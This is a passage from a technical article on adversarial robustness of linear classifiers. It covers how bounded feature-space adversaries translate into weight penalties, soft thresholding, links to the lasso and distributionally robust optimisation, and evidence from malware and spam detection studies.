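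Malware detection is closer to the problem that motivates this analysis. Irawan and Atmajaya (2026), in *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations*, tested linear detectors on about 100,000 Android apps. They compared a logistic regression with a mixed penalty on its weights, a version with a loss that limits the influence of extreme examples, and a combination of the two. When an adversary who knew the models completely could change each feature by up to 0.10, the F1 score fell by 68–84%. F1 combines the share of malware caught (recall) with the share of alarms that are correct (precision). The modified loss improved F1 by 4–9% when the limit on feature changes was moderate, and combining the models helped only slightly.

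Recall fell the most, as one would expect when malware authors disguise their apps and honest developers have no reason to. If the adversary altered only the positive inputs in the running example, at ε = 0.3, the classifier would catch 55.6% of the positives instead of 92.1%, while its accuracy on the negatives would stay the same. Overall accuracy would be 73.9%, which understates how poorly the classifier detects positives.

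Irawan and Atmajaya report that the multi-step attack consistently did more damage than the single-step attack. On a single linear model with two classes, the multi-step attack should have no advantage if both attacks use their full budget, so the single-step results may understate the damage.

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) finds that Android malware detectors lose accuracy on both clean and attacked apps as the time gap between training and test data grows. Retraining on newer apps reduces the loss of robustness but does not eliminate it. Tests on apps from the same period as the training data may therefore overstate how well a detector will work on newer apps.

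### Could a real file or message change in this way?

In the formula, an input is a list of numbers that the adversary can edit freely. Real attackers have to edit an app, a message or network traffic, and those edits determine how the numbers change. Many features of Android apps record whether something is present, such as a permission or a web address. Such a feature can only be 0 or 1, so changing it by 0.10 describes an app that could not exist. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) gives similar examples from network traffic, where careless changes to the features can produce negative byte counts or fractions of a packet.

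Irawan and Atmajaya altered feature values rather than working apps, as they acknowledge in their title. This is a serious objection to reading the Android figures as forecasts. Two kinds of evidence help us judge how much difference it makes.

In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) attacked a detector, then corrected each altered record to satisfy rules such as "durations cannot be negative". At ε = 0.1, the correction cut the success rate of the single-step attack from 63.7% to 51.5% and that of the multi-step attack from 74.6% to 58.8%. Impossible changes therefore accounted for some of the damage, but most of it remained after the correction. The detector was a neural network, so the exact figures may not carry over to linear models. Because the rules were enforced only after the attack,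 an adversary who searched only among valid records might succeed more often.

Attacks on real apps provide more direct evidence. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain that there is generally no way to turn a desired list of feature values back into a working program. Adding code to produce one benign-looking feature also brings in others, which they call side-effect features, some of which can make the app look more suspicious. The modified app must also still run, keep its malicious function and look plausible to an inspector.

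In experiments on a dataset of 170,000 apps, Pierazzi and colleagues produced modified apps that evaded Drebin. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and the attack took a few minutes per app on average. It also evaded a hardened version of Drebin, whose more even weights force an attacker to change more features. They checked that the modified apps would install and start on an emulator, though they could not test every function.

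Their attack also shows that a small ε can be too strict a limit. A malware author who can add harmless code has little reason to keep the total change small, as long as the app works and does not look odd, and is constrained more by which features can be changed.

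## How a bounded adversary becomes a penalty on the weights

Robust training looks for the weights that do best after the worst permitted change to every training example. With n training examples, the problem is

min over w of (1/n) Σ_j [ max over ‖δ_j‖ ≤ ε of g(−y_j w·(x_j + δ_j)) ].

Here δ_j is the vector of changes to the features of example j, and ‖·‖ is the norm that defines the budget. The function g is the loss written in terms of the negative margin, so it rises as the margin falls. For logistic loss, g(z) = ln(1 + e^z), and for hinge loss, g(z) = max(0, 1 + z). This is a min-max problem because the defender minimises the same loss that the adversary maximises.

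The inner maximum has no simple formula for a neural network, so training requires a search for a bad change to each example at every step. For a linear classifier, the maximum can be found with a line of algebra.

### Solving for the adversary's move

The adversary affects the loss only through the margin, so the worst change is the one that lowers the margin most. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the largest possible fall is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as the previous section derived. For any other norm, it is ε‖w‖_*, where ‖w‖_* is the dual norm: the largest value of w·δ that any change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 can reach. Every example loses the same amount of margin, so the training problem becomes

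min over w of (1/n) Σ_j g(ε‖w‖_* − y_j w·x_j).

The adversary no longer appears in the problem, which now has a penalty on the weights instead. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this form for logistic regression under an ℓ∞ budget. They wanted it because their logistic regression, which misclassified 1.6% of handwritten 3s and 7s, misclassified 99% once an adversary could change each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, extend the closed form to convex losses in general. The new objective is also convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

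### Three budgets and their penalties

Each of the three standard budgets has its own dual norm. For the weights 0.8 and 0.6 used earlier, these norms are 1.4, 1.0 and 0.8, the same amounts by which the three adversaries lowered the margin of 1.3.

An example with two features, whose label strengths are 1.0 and 0.8, shows how the penalties affect the weights. For each penalty, we look for the weights that minimize it while reaching a mean margin of 1.

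| Limit on the adversary | Penalty on the weights | Weights with equal penalty form | Cheapest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest change (ℓ∞) | sum of absolute weights (ℓ1) | a square standing on one corner | (1, 0) |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | Euclidean length (ℓ2) | a circle | (0.61, 0.49) |
| total change (ℓ1) | largest absolute weight (ℓ∞) | a square lying on one side | (0.56, 0.56) |

On a graph with the two weights as axes, the pairs of weights with a mean margin of 1 form a sloping straight line. Each shape in the table can be grown outwards from the origin until it touches this line. The square on its corner has its corners on the axes, so it nearly always touches the line where one weight is zero. The upright square has its corners on the diagonals, so it touches the line where both weights have the same size. The circle has no corners and touches the line at weights proportional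 to the label strengths.

Small increases in weight show the same pattern. Under the ℓ1 penalty, adding 0.01 of weight to an unused feature raises the penalty as much as adding 0.01 to the largest weight, so a weak feature may never be worth including. Under the Euclidean penalty, adding a tiny weight to an unused feature barely raises the penalty, so nearly every feature gets some weight. The ℓ∞ penalty depends only on the largest weight, so the others can grow to that size without raising it. An adversary who can alter every feature slightly therefore leads to sparse weights, while one with a limited total change leads to even weights. A later section describes algorithms for producing even weights.

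The picture leaves out noise, which gives a reason to spread weight over many features whatever the penalty. The running example includes it.

### The running example after robust training

All the label strengths in the running example are positive, so no weight should be negative. By the earlier formula, accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack then rises with Σw_i(a_i − ε) / √(Σw_i²). A feature with a_i below ε can only reduce the sum on top, so its best weight is zero. For the remaining features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives weights proportional to a_i − ε. The robust weights are therefore

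w_i ∝ max(a_i − ε, 0).

Statisticians call this operation soft thresholding. It subtracts a constant from every value and sets any negative result to zero. Dobriban and colleagues prove that it gives the best linear classifier for two Gaussian classes with independent, equal noise. Logistic loss again makes each weight twice its thresholded label strength, so each weight falls by 2ε, or to zero if it was smaller than that.

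| Budget ε | Strong weight | Each weak weight | Weak-to-strong ratio | Accuracy under attack | Same attack, standard weights | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 84.8% | 83.9% | 91.3% |
| 0.15 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 81.2% | 78.2% | 89.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 78.8% | 71.4% | 84.1% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 75.8% | 55.6% | 84.1% |

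At ε = 0.1, robust training halves the weights on the weak features. This raises accuracy under attack by less than one percentage point and lowers accuracy on clean data by almost as much, so it improves overall accuracy only if about half or more of all inputs are altered. At ε = 0.3, only the strong feature keeps any weight. Accuracy rises by 20 points under attack and falls by 8 on clean data, so robust training improves overall accuracy once roughly 28% of inputs are altered.

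A feature that hurts accuracy at its standard weight can help at a smaller one. At ε = 0.15, the standard classifier does worse than the strong feature alone, which reaches 80.2% accuracy. Adding the weak features at a quarter of their standard weight raises accuracy to 81.2%.

At ε = 0.3, a non-linear classifier can do no better than the best linear one. Suppose the adversary moves the strong feature by the full 0.3 towards the other class, but each weak feature by only 0.2. The altered inputs are again Gaussian, with a label strength of 0.7 for the strong feature and zero for the weak features, which are now pure noise. No classifier can exceed Φ(0.7), or 75.8%, on such data. A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves this accuracy against every permitted attack, so it is optimal. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*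 (2021) proves the general version of this argument. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, also show that linear classifiers are optimal for Gaussian data when a norm limits the adversary.

When the noise is correlated across features, thresholding the label strengths no longer works. The best robust classifier is still linear, but *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) obtains its weights by solving a convex optimisation problem. This amounts to finding the permitted shift that makes the two classes hardest to tell apart, then computing the standard weights for the shifted classes.

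Simple thresholding would remove the suppressor in the earlier two-feature example at any budget, because its label strength is zero. The correct calculation at ε = 0.3 keeps it, with a weight −0.57 times that of the informative feature instead of −0.8. Accuracy under attack is then 79.5%, compared with 77.8% for the standard weights and 75.8% for the informative feature alone. The suppressor's weight reaches zero only at a budget of about 0.44.

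### Inside the loss or added to it

Penalties on weights are much older than robust training. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the squared prediction error, and the lasso adds a multiple of the sum of absolute weights. Many programs offer both penalties for logistic regression. Robust training under an ℓ∞ budget also penalises absolute weights, but it subtracts the penalty from the margin inside the loss function.

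Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an inside penalty can fade as predictions become confident. Under logistic loss, an example whose margin after the attack is m changes weight w_i in proportion to

(y·x_i − ε·sign(w_i)) / (1 + e^m).

In the gradient, the data term and the penalty term are both divided by 1 + e^m, where m is the margin after the attack. At a margin of 5, the factor 1/(1 + e^m) is 0.007, so an example that is still safely classified after the attack barely changes the weights. A penalty added to the loss instead pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with the same force λ, however well the classifier is doing.

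In the running example, an ℓ1 penalty added to the logistic loss also gives soft-thresholded weights, but the threshold is λ divided by the average of 1/(1 + e^m) over the data. With the standard weights, that average is about 0.115, so a small λ has the same effect as an adversary with a budget of nearly nine times λ. On data that are easier to classify, the average is lower and the same λ removes stronger features. In robust training, the threshold is always ε, which is in the same units as the features, so an analyst can compare it with the changes an attacker could plausibly make.

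Goodfellow and colleagues trained neural networks to classify handwritten digits. Training against an adversary with ε = 0.25 worked well. When they instead added an ℓ1 penalty to the first layer, a coefficient of just 0.0025 was too large and left the network with more than 5% error on its own training data. The hundredfold gap is only an illustration, because coefficients and budgets have different units and the mismatch is worse in deep networks than in linear models. Still, it is a reason not to copy a budget into a penalty setting.

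When some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly even after the attack, robust training makes the weights grow without limit, as standard training does on separable data, whereas an added penalty always keeps them finite. If the classifier already fits its training data poorly, the penalty inside the loss never fades, and robust training makes the fit worse.

### The adversaries behind older penalties

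An added penalty also has an exact interpretation as an adversary, though a different one. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, studied the SVM, which minimises hinge loss plus a penalty on the weights. They suppose that the adversary has a single allowance c to share among all the training examples. If no linear classifier gets every example right, the worst total hinge loss equals

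c‖w‖_* + Σ_j max(0, 1 − y_j w·x_j),

which is the ordinary penalised SVM.

If the data are not separable, any linear classifier misclassifies at least one example. That example's hinge loss rises as fast as its margin falls, so an adversary who uses the whole allowance to move it adds exactly c‖w‖_* to the total loss. Dividing the allowance among several examples cannot add more, because hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls. For separable data, the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst case.

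This result helps reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. Xu and colleagues call separate budgets for each example overly conservative, while Goodfellow and colleagues consider the added penalty more pessimistic. The two groups hold different quantities fixed. If any single example may change by up to c, giving every example its own budget of c multiplies the total by the number of examples. But if the average change is fixed at ε, a shared budget is more dangerous because the adversary can concentrate it where it does the most harm.

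For a spam filter, a separate budget for each message seems the better model, because spammers can edit every message they send, and leaving one alone does not let them change another more. A shared budget fits accidental errors better, since these rarely all push in the worst direction at once. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why ordinary penalised classifiers often outperform classifiers built for separate budgets when the disturbances resemble noise.

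*Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008), a companion paper on regression, treats the training data as a table with a row for each example and a column for each feature. The adversary may change column i by a vector of Euclidean length at most c_i. The worst change moves every column along the vector of current prediction errors, so the changes add up. The largest possible length of the error vector is then its original length plus Σc_i|w_i|. Minimising this sum is the square-root lasso, which differs from the lasso only in leaving the error unsquared and gives the same solutions once the penalty is rescaled. A feature that the adversary can change more has a larger c_i and so gets a heavier penalty.

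Xu and colleagues use this result to explain that the lasso produces zeros because a feature gets a non-zero weight only if it stays relevant under every permitted disturbance. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes this as relying only on the most stable features. Here, "stable" has to refer to the feature's relation to the label. Low variation within each class isn't enough, since the steady word in the earlier spam example had that and was still the first to fail.

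Xu and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that favours sparse weights cannot be stable in another sense, namely that removing one training example barely changes the result. An ℓ1 penalty may therefore set different weights to zero when the training data change slightly, which matters to anyone who treats the features with nonzero weights as the important ones.

### What linear regression adds

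Regression predicts a number instead of a class, and its robust version has a similar closed form. With squared error, the loss on each example under attack is

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖_*)².

In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) compared adversarial training with the lasso and ridge regression on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. As the ℓ∞ budget grew, the weights followed almost the same paths as the lasso's, reaching zero one after another. Weights trained against a Euclidean adversary resembled those of ridge regression at small budgets, but they all dropped abruptly to zero at a budget of about 0.3 instead of shrinking gradually as ridge weights do.

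The later paper by Ribeiro and colleagues shows that, under an ℓ∞ limit, all weights are zero exactly when the budget ε is at least the largest value of |Σ_j y_j·x_ij| / Σ_j|y_j| among the features, where x_ij is the value of feature i in example j. If y takes only the values +1 and −1, this cutoff is the largest label strength in the training data. The same cutoff applies in the running example, where soft thresholding removes even the strong feature at a budget of 1.0.

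When there are more features than examples, many sets of weights usually fit the training data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that for every budget up to a certain threshold, robust training picks the one of these sets with the smallest dual norm. Ridge and lasso only approach such a fit as their penalties shrink to zero.

Suppose a single example has target 1, prediction b and a feature vector of length 1, and the adversary has a Euclidean budget of ε. The loss under attack is the square of |1 − b| + ε|b|. Raising b from 0 to 1 reduces the first term by 1 and increases the second by ε, so the best choice is b = 1, a perfect fit, when ε is below 1, and b = 0 when ε is above 1. Ridge regression instead minimises (1 − b)² + λb², which gives b = 1/(1 + λ), and this is less than 1 for any λ > 0.

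Below the threshold, changing the size of the budget need not change the weights, but the choice of norm still matters. An ℓ∞ budget gives the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, while a Euclidean budget gives the one with the shortest weight vector. The Euclidean solution can become more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks as features are added, because the bound on its extra error grows with the square root of the number of features.

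### Choosing the budget without knowing the noise

To guarantee good predictions with the lasso, λ has to be proportional to the noise level in the target, which is usually unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a comparable guarantee for robust training under an ℓ∞ budget that doesn't require knowing the noise level. The budget can be proportional to M√(ln d / n), where M is the largest absolute value of any feature, d the number of features and n the number of examples.

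Expanding the worst-case squared loss gives the middle term 2ε·|y − w·x|·‖w‖_*, a penalty on the weights multiplied by the size of the prediction error. Noisier data have larger errors, so the penalty grows with the noise without any change to ε. The lasso's penalty lacks this factor, so it doesn't grow with the noise automatically.

This budget protects against fitting noise in a limited sample, and four times as much data halves it. A spam filter's operator is concerned with how much spammers can edit their messages, which does not shrink as the operator collects more mail. Even for a known attack, the best training budget is uncertain. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, it was not always the budget the adversary used at test time.

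These methods were slow on large problems until *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) introduced dedicated solvers. The absolute values in the penalty have kinks, which slow ordinary gradient descent. For classification, the new solver moves the penalty into a separate variable with a constraint, so the remaining objective is smooth. The error after k steps then shrinks in proportion to 1/k, or 1/k² with acceleration, instead of 1/√k. For regression, the solver solves a series of weighted ridge problems.

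On whole-genome data for 504 lines of wheat, it finished in under five minutes, while a general-purpose solver had not finished after a day. With the default budget, robust training explained 35% of the variation in a plant trait. The lasso explained 38% with a penalty chosen by cross-validation, which tests many penalties on held-out data. The uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely, so the default budget seems to lose little accuracy.

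### Adversaries who move a whole dataset

Distributionally robust optimisation puts these results in a common framework. Its adversary replaces the training distribution with a nearby one, and the defender minimises the loss on the worst replacement. A common measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. The type-1 distance measures the average movement per point, and the type-∞ distance measures the largest movement of any point.

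A limit on the largest movement gives every example its own budget, so the result is again robust training, with the penalty inside the loss. A limit on the average movement resembles the shared allowance of Xu and colleagues, and the penalty is added to the loss. *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives such penalised forms for both logistic and hinge loss, with the radius of the permitted region setting the penalty. For logistic loss, *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalised form holds when the adversary cannot change labels. Fitting an ordinary penalised logistic regression therefore already amounts to training against such an adversary.

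*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) covers linear regression with squared error for the whole range from type 2, which gives the square-root lasso, to type ∞. The type determines how unevenly the adversary can divide its budget among examples. Every type allows a budget that does not depend on the noise level, and as data accumulate, the guaranteed error shrinks at the same rate for all types. In simulations with four types, the choice of type made little difference to errors on clean data. Those errors are weak evidence about test-time attacks, where it matters more whether examples share a budget or have separate ones.

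Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, argue that a classifier can need both kinds of protection. Robust training often overfits: the classifier resists attacks on its training examples much better than attacks on new ones. Their method combines an adversary at test time with uncertainty about the training distribution. If labels cannot change, the objective is

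(1/n) Σ_j ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖_* − y_j w·x_j)) + λ‖w‖.

The penalty inside the loss accounts for the attack, and the one added to the loss accounts for the limited sample. The two may use different norms. The problem remains convex, so it is practical to solve.

Selvi and colleagues tested five methods on ten public datasets, with 15% of each dataset for training and a Euclidean attack of strength 0.05. Standard logistic regression had the highest error, followed by robust training alone. The combined method did better than both, and a version that also used synthetic data did best. The synthetic data came from a generator fitted to another 45% of each dataset, so that version had extra information. Comparing robust training alone with the combined method is fairer, and the result supports using both penalties when training data are scarce. All the tests assumed that the defender knew the attack's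 strength and norm.

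## Which weights shrink and which survive

The soft-thresholding formula relies on Gaussian noise that is independent and equal across features. Chalasani and colleagues prove a result that holds for almost any distribution of the features, but it describes only a single training step, not the final weights.

### One step of robust training

Stochastic gradient descent draws one example at random and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss on it. As before, robust training under an ℓ∞ budget adjusts weight w_i in proportion to

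s·(y·x_i − ε·sign(w_i)),

where s is the slope of the loss at the example's margin after the attack, which is 1/(1 + e^m) for logistic loss.

Suppose the weight is positive. The average of the bracket over all examples is a_i − ε. If the slope had nothing to do with the feature, the average adjustment would be the average slope, s̄, times this difference. But examples where the feature points strongly to the right class tend to have larger margins and smaller slopes, so they count for less. The average adjustment is therefore at most

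s̄·(a_i − ε).

If the budget exceeds the label strength, this bound is negative and the weight shrinks on average, at a rate of at least s̄ times the difference. A weight with the wrong sign shrinks faster, because its label strength adds to the budget instead of offsetting it. The adversary has no reason to change a feature whose weight is exactly zero, so on average that weight grows by s̄·a_i in the right direction.

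If the budget is below the label strength, the bound is positive, but that doesn't guarantee that a weight grows. Weights near zero do grow, because the bound becomes exact there, but larger weights may grow or shrink.

The theorem assumes that the loss is convex and never increases with the margin, which is true of logistic and hinge loss, and that the features are centred between the classes. It also makes a more restrictive assumption, that the feature is independent of all the others once the label is known. Chalasani and colleagues relax this by letting features within a group depend on one another as long as the group is independent of the rest. The bound then applies to an average over the group, weighted by each feature's absolute weight.

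Independence matters because a feature with zero label strength can keep a sizeable weight if it shares noise with the informative feature. The suppressor keeps such a weight at a budget of 0.3.

The table gives the bound and the actual average change in the running example for one step of size 1 from the standard weights, against an adversary with ε = 0.3. The average slope at that step is 0.45.

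| Feature | Weight before the step | a_i − ε | Upper bound on average change | Actual average change | Weight after full robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2.0 | 0.7 | +0.32 | +0.08 | 1.4 |
| Each weak | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0 |

The weak weights shrink about twice as fast as the bound requires. The strong weight grows at first, but robust training eventually reduces it from 2.0 to 1.4. Under attack the weak features cause many errors, which more weight on the strong feature helps correct. Once the weak weights are gone, the extra weight is no longer needed, so the first step is a misleading guide to the strong weight's final value. Chalasani and colleagues say they study updates because the final solution is hard to characterise.

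### Eight useful features and eight random ones

A 2018 version of the same paper tested the idea on 1,000 artificial data points with 16 features. Eight features were identical copies of one predictive feature with a label strength of about 0.4, and the other eight were random.

| Training | Total weight of predictive features | Total weight of random features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.724 | 0.661 | 0.676 |
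| Robust, ε = 1.0 | 0.205 | 0.001 | 0.676 |

Under standard training, the average weight is 0.09 for a predictive feature and 0.08 for a random one, so ranking features by weight would barely separate the two kinds. Robust training removes about 72% of the weight on the predictive features and almost all of the weight on the random ones.

Chance seems to explain most of the weight on the random features. If the features take the values +1 and −1, as the reported figures suggest, a random feature's measured label strength in 1,000 examples will typically be about 0.03 away from zero. Logistic regression fitted to such data would give eight random features a total absolute weight of about 0.44. Tsipras and colleagues make the same point with coin tosses. The numbers of heads and tails in N tosses of a fair coin typically differ by roughly √N, and a standard classifier will use that imbalance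 to make predictions.

Under the same assumption, the accuracies are identical because both classifiers follow the predictive feature. The eight copies act as a single feature with a weight of 0.724, while the random features can shift the score by only 0.661, even when they all point the other way. The random weights therefore never changed a prediction, although they would mislead anyone who read them.

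The theorem predicts that the weights of both the predictive and the random features shrink at ε = 1.0, with those of the random features shrinking faster. It doesn't explain why the predictive features kept a weight of 0.205, and the paper's explanation is only tentative. The exact solution can show what should have happened to these weights.

Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The average loss under attack is therefore at least

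g( ε·Σ|w_i| − Σw_i·a_i ) ≥ g( Σ|w_i|·(ε − |a_i|) ).

If the budget exceeds every label strength, any nonzero weight makes the sum on the right positive and raises the loss above g(0), the loss when all weights are zero. Setting every weight to zero is therefore the unique best solution under logistic loss, regardless of how the features depend on one another. Tsipras and colleagues use similar reasoning to prove that exact robust training gives zero weight to the weak features in their dataset.

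In the synthetic test, the adversary's budget was 1.0 and the largest label strength was about 0.4, so perfect robust training would have set every weight to zero. The reported weights have an average logistic loss under attack of at least 0.757, compared with 0.693 for all-zero weights. The surviving weights therefore seem to be partly due to the optimiser.

The starting point may be one reason. If training begins with all weights at zero, the attack has no effect on the first step, which moves each weight in proportion to how strongly its feature predicts the label. Weights on predictive features grow, while those on random features barely move. Later steps shrink all of them, but if those steps become smaller or training stops early, some of the initial growth remains. The experiment is decent evidence that weights on weaker features shrink faster, but poor evidence that robust training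 preserves useful features at such a large budget.

### Advertising, mushrooms and email

The 2018 version also reports results on advertising campaign data. A budget of 0.01 reduced the number of significant weights by a factor of about 20 for some campaigns, and the factor ranged from about 6 to 33.

A small budget can remove many weights when the features are categories. Software usually turns a category into a set of yes-or-no features, one per value, and most values are rare. Suppose a word appears in 2% of spam and never in legitimate mail. The word always indicates spam, but its label strength is only 0.01, half the difference between the two rates. If it is independent of the other features given the label, robust training with a budget of 0.01 drops it. When the classes are equally common, the same budget drops every such value that occurs in fewer than 1% of examples, however informative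 it is. A shorter list of weights may therefore be missing some rare but decisive features.

The 2020 version tests logistic regression on two public datasets. Mushroom has about 8,100 examples with 22 categorical features, and the task is to tell edible mushrooms from the rest. Spambase has 4,601 emails with 57 numerical features. Chalasani and colleagues measure sparseness with the Gini index, which is 0 when all values are equal and close to 1 when a single value dominates. They apply it to the features' contributions to a prediction, which for a linear classifier depend on each feature's weight times its value.

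In the running example, the Gini index of the weights is 0.13 after standard training, 0.23 after robust training at ε = 0.1, and 0.96 after robust training at ε = 0.2, where only the strong feature is left.

| Dataset | Method | Rise in Gini index | Loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Robust training, ε = 0.1 | 0.06 | 2.5 |
| Mushroom | ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.02 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
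| Spambase | Robust training, ε = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.9 |
| Spambase | ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

In both datasets, several features that had a clear effect on the standard classifier had almost none on the robust one. The average gains in sparsity are more modest, partly because the Mushroom data are mostly zeros, so feature contributions are sparse even with standard training.

The 2018 version claims that an ordinary ℓ1 penalty cannot match robust training in concentrating the weights, but the 2020 version finds that the penalty does almost as well for logistic regression. At the settings shown in the table, the two methods do about equally well on Mushroom. On Spambase, the penalty produces slightly less sparse weights than robust training but loses much less accuracy.

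This fits the theory, since both methods penalise the sum of the absolute weights. A caption in the 2020 version still describes robust training as having a significantly better trade-off between accuracy and sparseness on all the plotted datasets, but the figures for Spambase fit this claim poorly.

Neural networks gave different results from linear classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, robust training raised the Gini index by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, while an ℓ1 penalty raised the index by 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. On handwritten digits, the index rose by 0.06 and 0.004 respectively. A penalty on a network's weights limits the connections between its layers, but many small connections can still add up to a strong dependence on one pixel. Robust training discourages that dependence directly, because the adversary changes the pixels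 themselves. The theorem doesn't cover networks with several layers, so the evidence for them is only experimental.

### The correlation threshold and its price

Tsipras and colleagues reach the same threshold by asking which features can help a classifier under attack. They conclude that, roughly, a feature helps if the absolute value of its label strength is at least ε.

One experiment used linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, with an adversary that could change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels with almost no relation to the label, while the robust classifier gave none to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a certain level. Standard training reached 92.1% accuracy on clean test images but only 15.0% under attack, compared with 74.7% under attack for robust training.

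The robust classifier's reported clean test accuracy, 70.1%, is lower than its reported test accuracy under attack. This is impossible because the adversary can leave an image unchanged, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint. The training accuracies, 94.1% clean and 76.1% under attack, are consistent with each other.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier, linear or not, faces this loss of clean accuracy on their artificial dataset, so the loss isn't a defect of the training method. The dataset has one strong feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time and many weak features that average η in one class and −η in the other. The adversary can shift each feature by up to 2η, which is exactly enough to make the weak features look as if they came from the other class.

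The strong feature is wrong on 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on only 1% of the data, so even if all of its errors fall within that 5%, it misclassifies at most 20% of those cases. It must rely on the weak features to get the rest right.

When the adversary flips the weak features of an example whose strong feature is right, the result looks just like a genuine example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier gets the attacked example right only if it would get the genuine one wrong, which happens at most 20% of the time. Since the strong feature is right in 95% of examples, accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 20%, or 19%. In general, if the clean error rate is δ and the strong feature is right in a share p of examples, accuracy under attack is at most δp/(1 − p).

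The argument depends on the strong feature being imperfect and the weak ones being very informative together. The conflict between clean and robust accuracy is milder if no classifier can reach 99% on clean data, or if the budget is well below 2η. In the running example, robust training at a budget of 0.1 lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Adding clean examples to robust training raises accuracy on clean data but lowers it under attack. In experiments with neural networks on CIFAR-10, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. Training only on attacked examples gave 79.6% accuracy on clean data and 41.9% under attack. Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked examples gave 84.7% on clean data and 37.6% under attack. The mix may suit an operator who expects only some inputs to be hostile.

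If the threshold explains what robust training does, dropping the features below it and training as usual might also produce a robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues tried this on the 5s and 7s. A standard classifier trained on only a few pixels strongly correlated with the label withstood the attack better than the robustly trained one. Adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack.

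Chalasani and colleagues object that filtering does not guarantee robustness and is cumbersome, since the data must be prepared again for every new cutoff. The inconvenience seems minor, but the objection about robustness has some force. At ε = 0.15 in the running example, the best classifier keeps the weak features at a quarter of their standard weight, but a filter followed by standard training can only drop them or give them their full weight.

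### Choosing a budget between weak and strong features

An operator who wants protection should set the budget according to what attackers can do. An analyst who only wants a shorter list of features can tune it instead. For this purpose, Chalasani and colleagues suggest trying several values and picking one that concentrates the weights without much loss of accuracy.

For the second purpose, the budget should lie above the label strengths that arise by chance and below those of the features worth keeping. For standardised features, chance strengths are typically about 1/√n, and the largest among many features is a few times that. This largest chance strength also governs the default budget of Ribeiro and colleagues, which grows with √(ln d / n).

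In the synthetic test, a budget of 0.1 would have been a much better choice than 1.0. The random features there have strengths of around 0.03 by chance, while the predictive feature has a strength of about 0.4. A budget of 0.1 is roughly three times the chance level, so it would almost certainly remove all eight random features. If the predictive feature agrees with the label 70% of the time, exact robust training with this budget would lower its total weight only from 0.85 to 0.67.

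Clean accuracy is an unreliable guide to choosing the budget. In the synthetic test, it was the same at budgets of 0 and 1.0, even though the exact solution keeps no features at 1.0. In the running example, every budget from 0.2 to just below 1.0 leaves only the strong feature and so produces identical predictions. An analyst who raises the budget until accuracy drops could therefore go far past the point where useful pruning ends. It is safer to first check the estimated label strengths for a gap where the budget can be set.

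Label strengths often run smoothly from zero upwards, so any budget removes some features that are nearly as good as the ones it keeps. Which features are removed also depends on how they are scaled. A budget of 0.3 removes the steady word in the earlier spam example if the features are raw word rates, but keeps it if they are standardised.

### Too few examples

Robust training can also remove weight from features that should keep it. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) constructs a case where this happens and the robust classifier does worse than the standard one, even under the attack it was trained for.

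In the dataset, one feature carries the signal and equals +6 or −6 according to the label, with no noise. The other 999 features are pure noise with variance 1. There are only 50 training examples. The adversary can change only the signal feature, by up to 4.5. Since 4.5 is less than 6, a classifier that used only the signal would never make an error.

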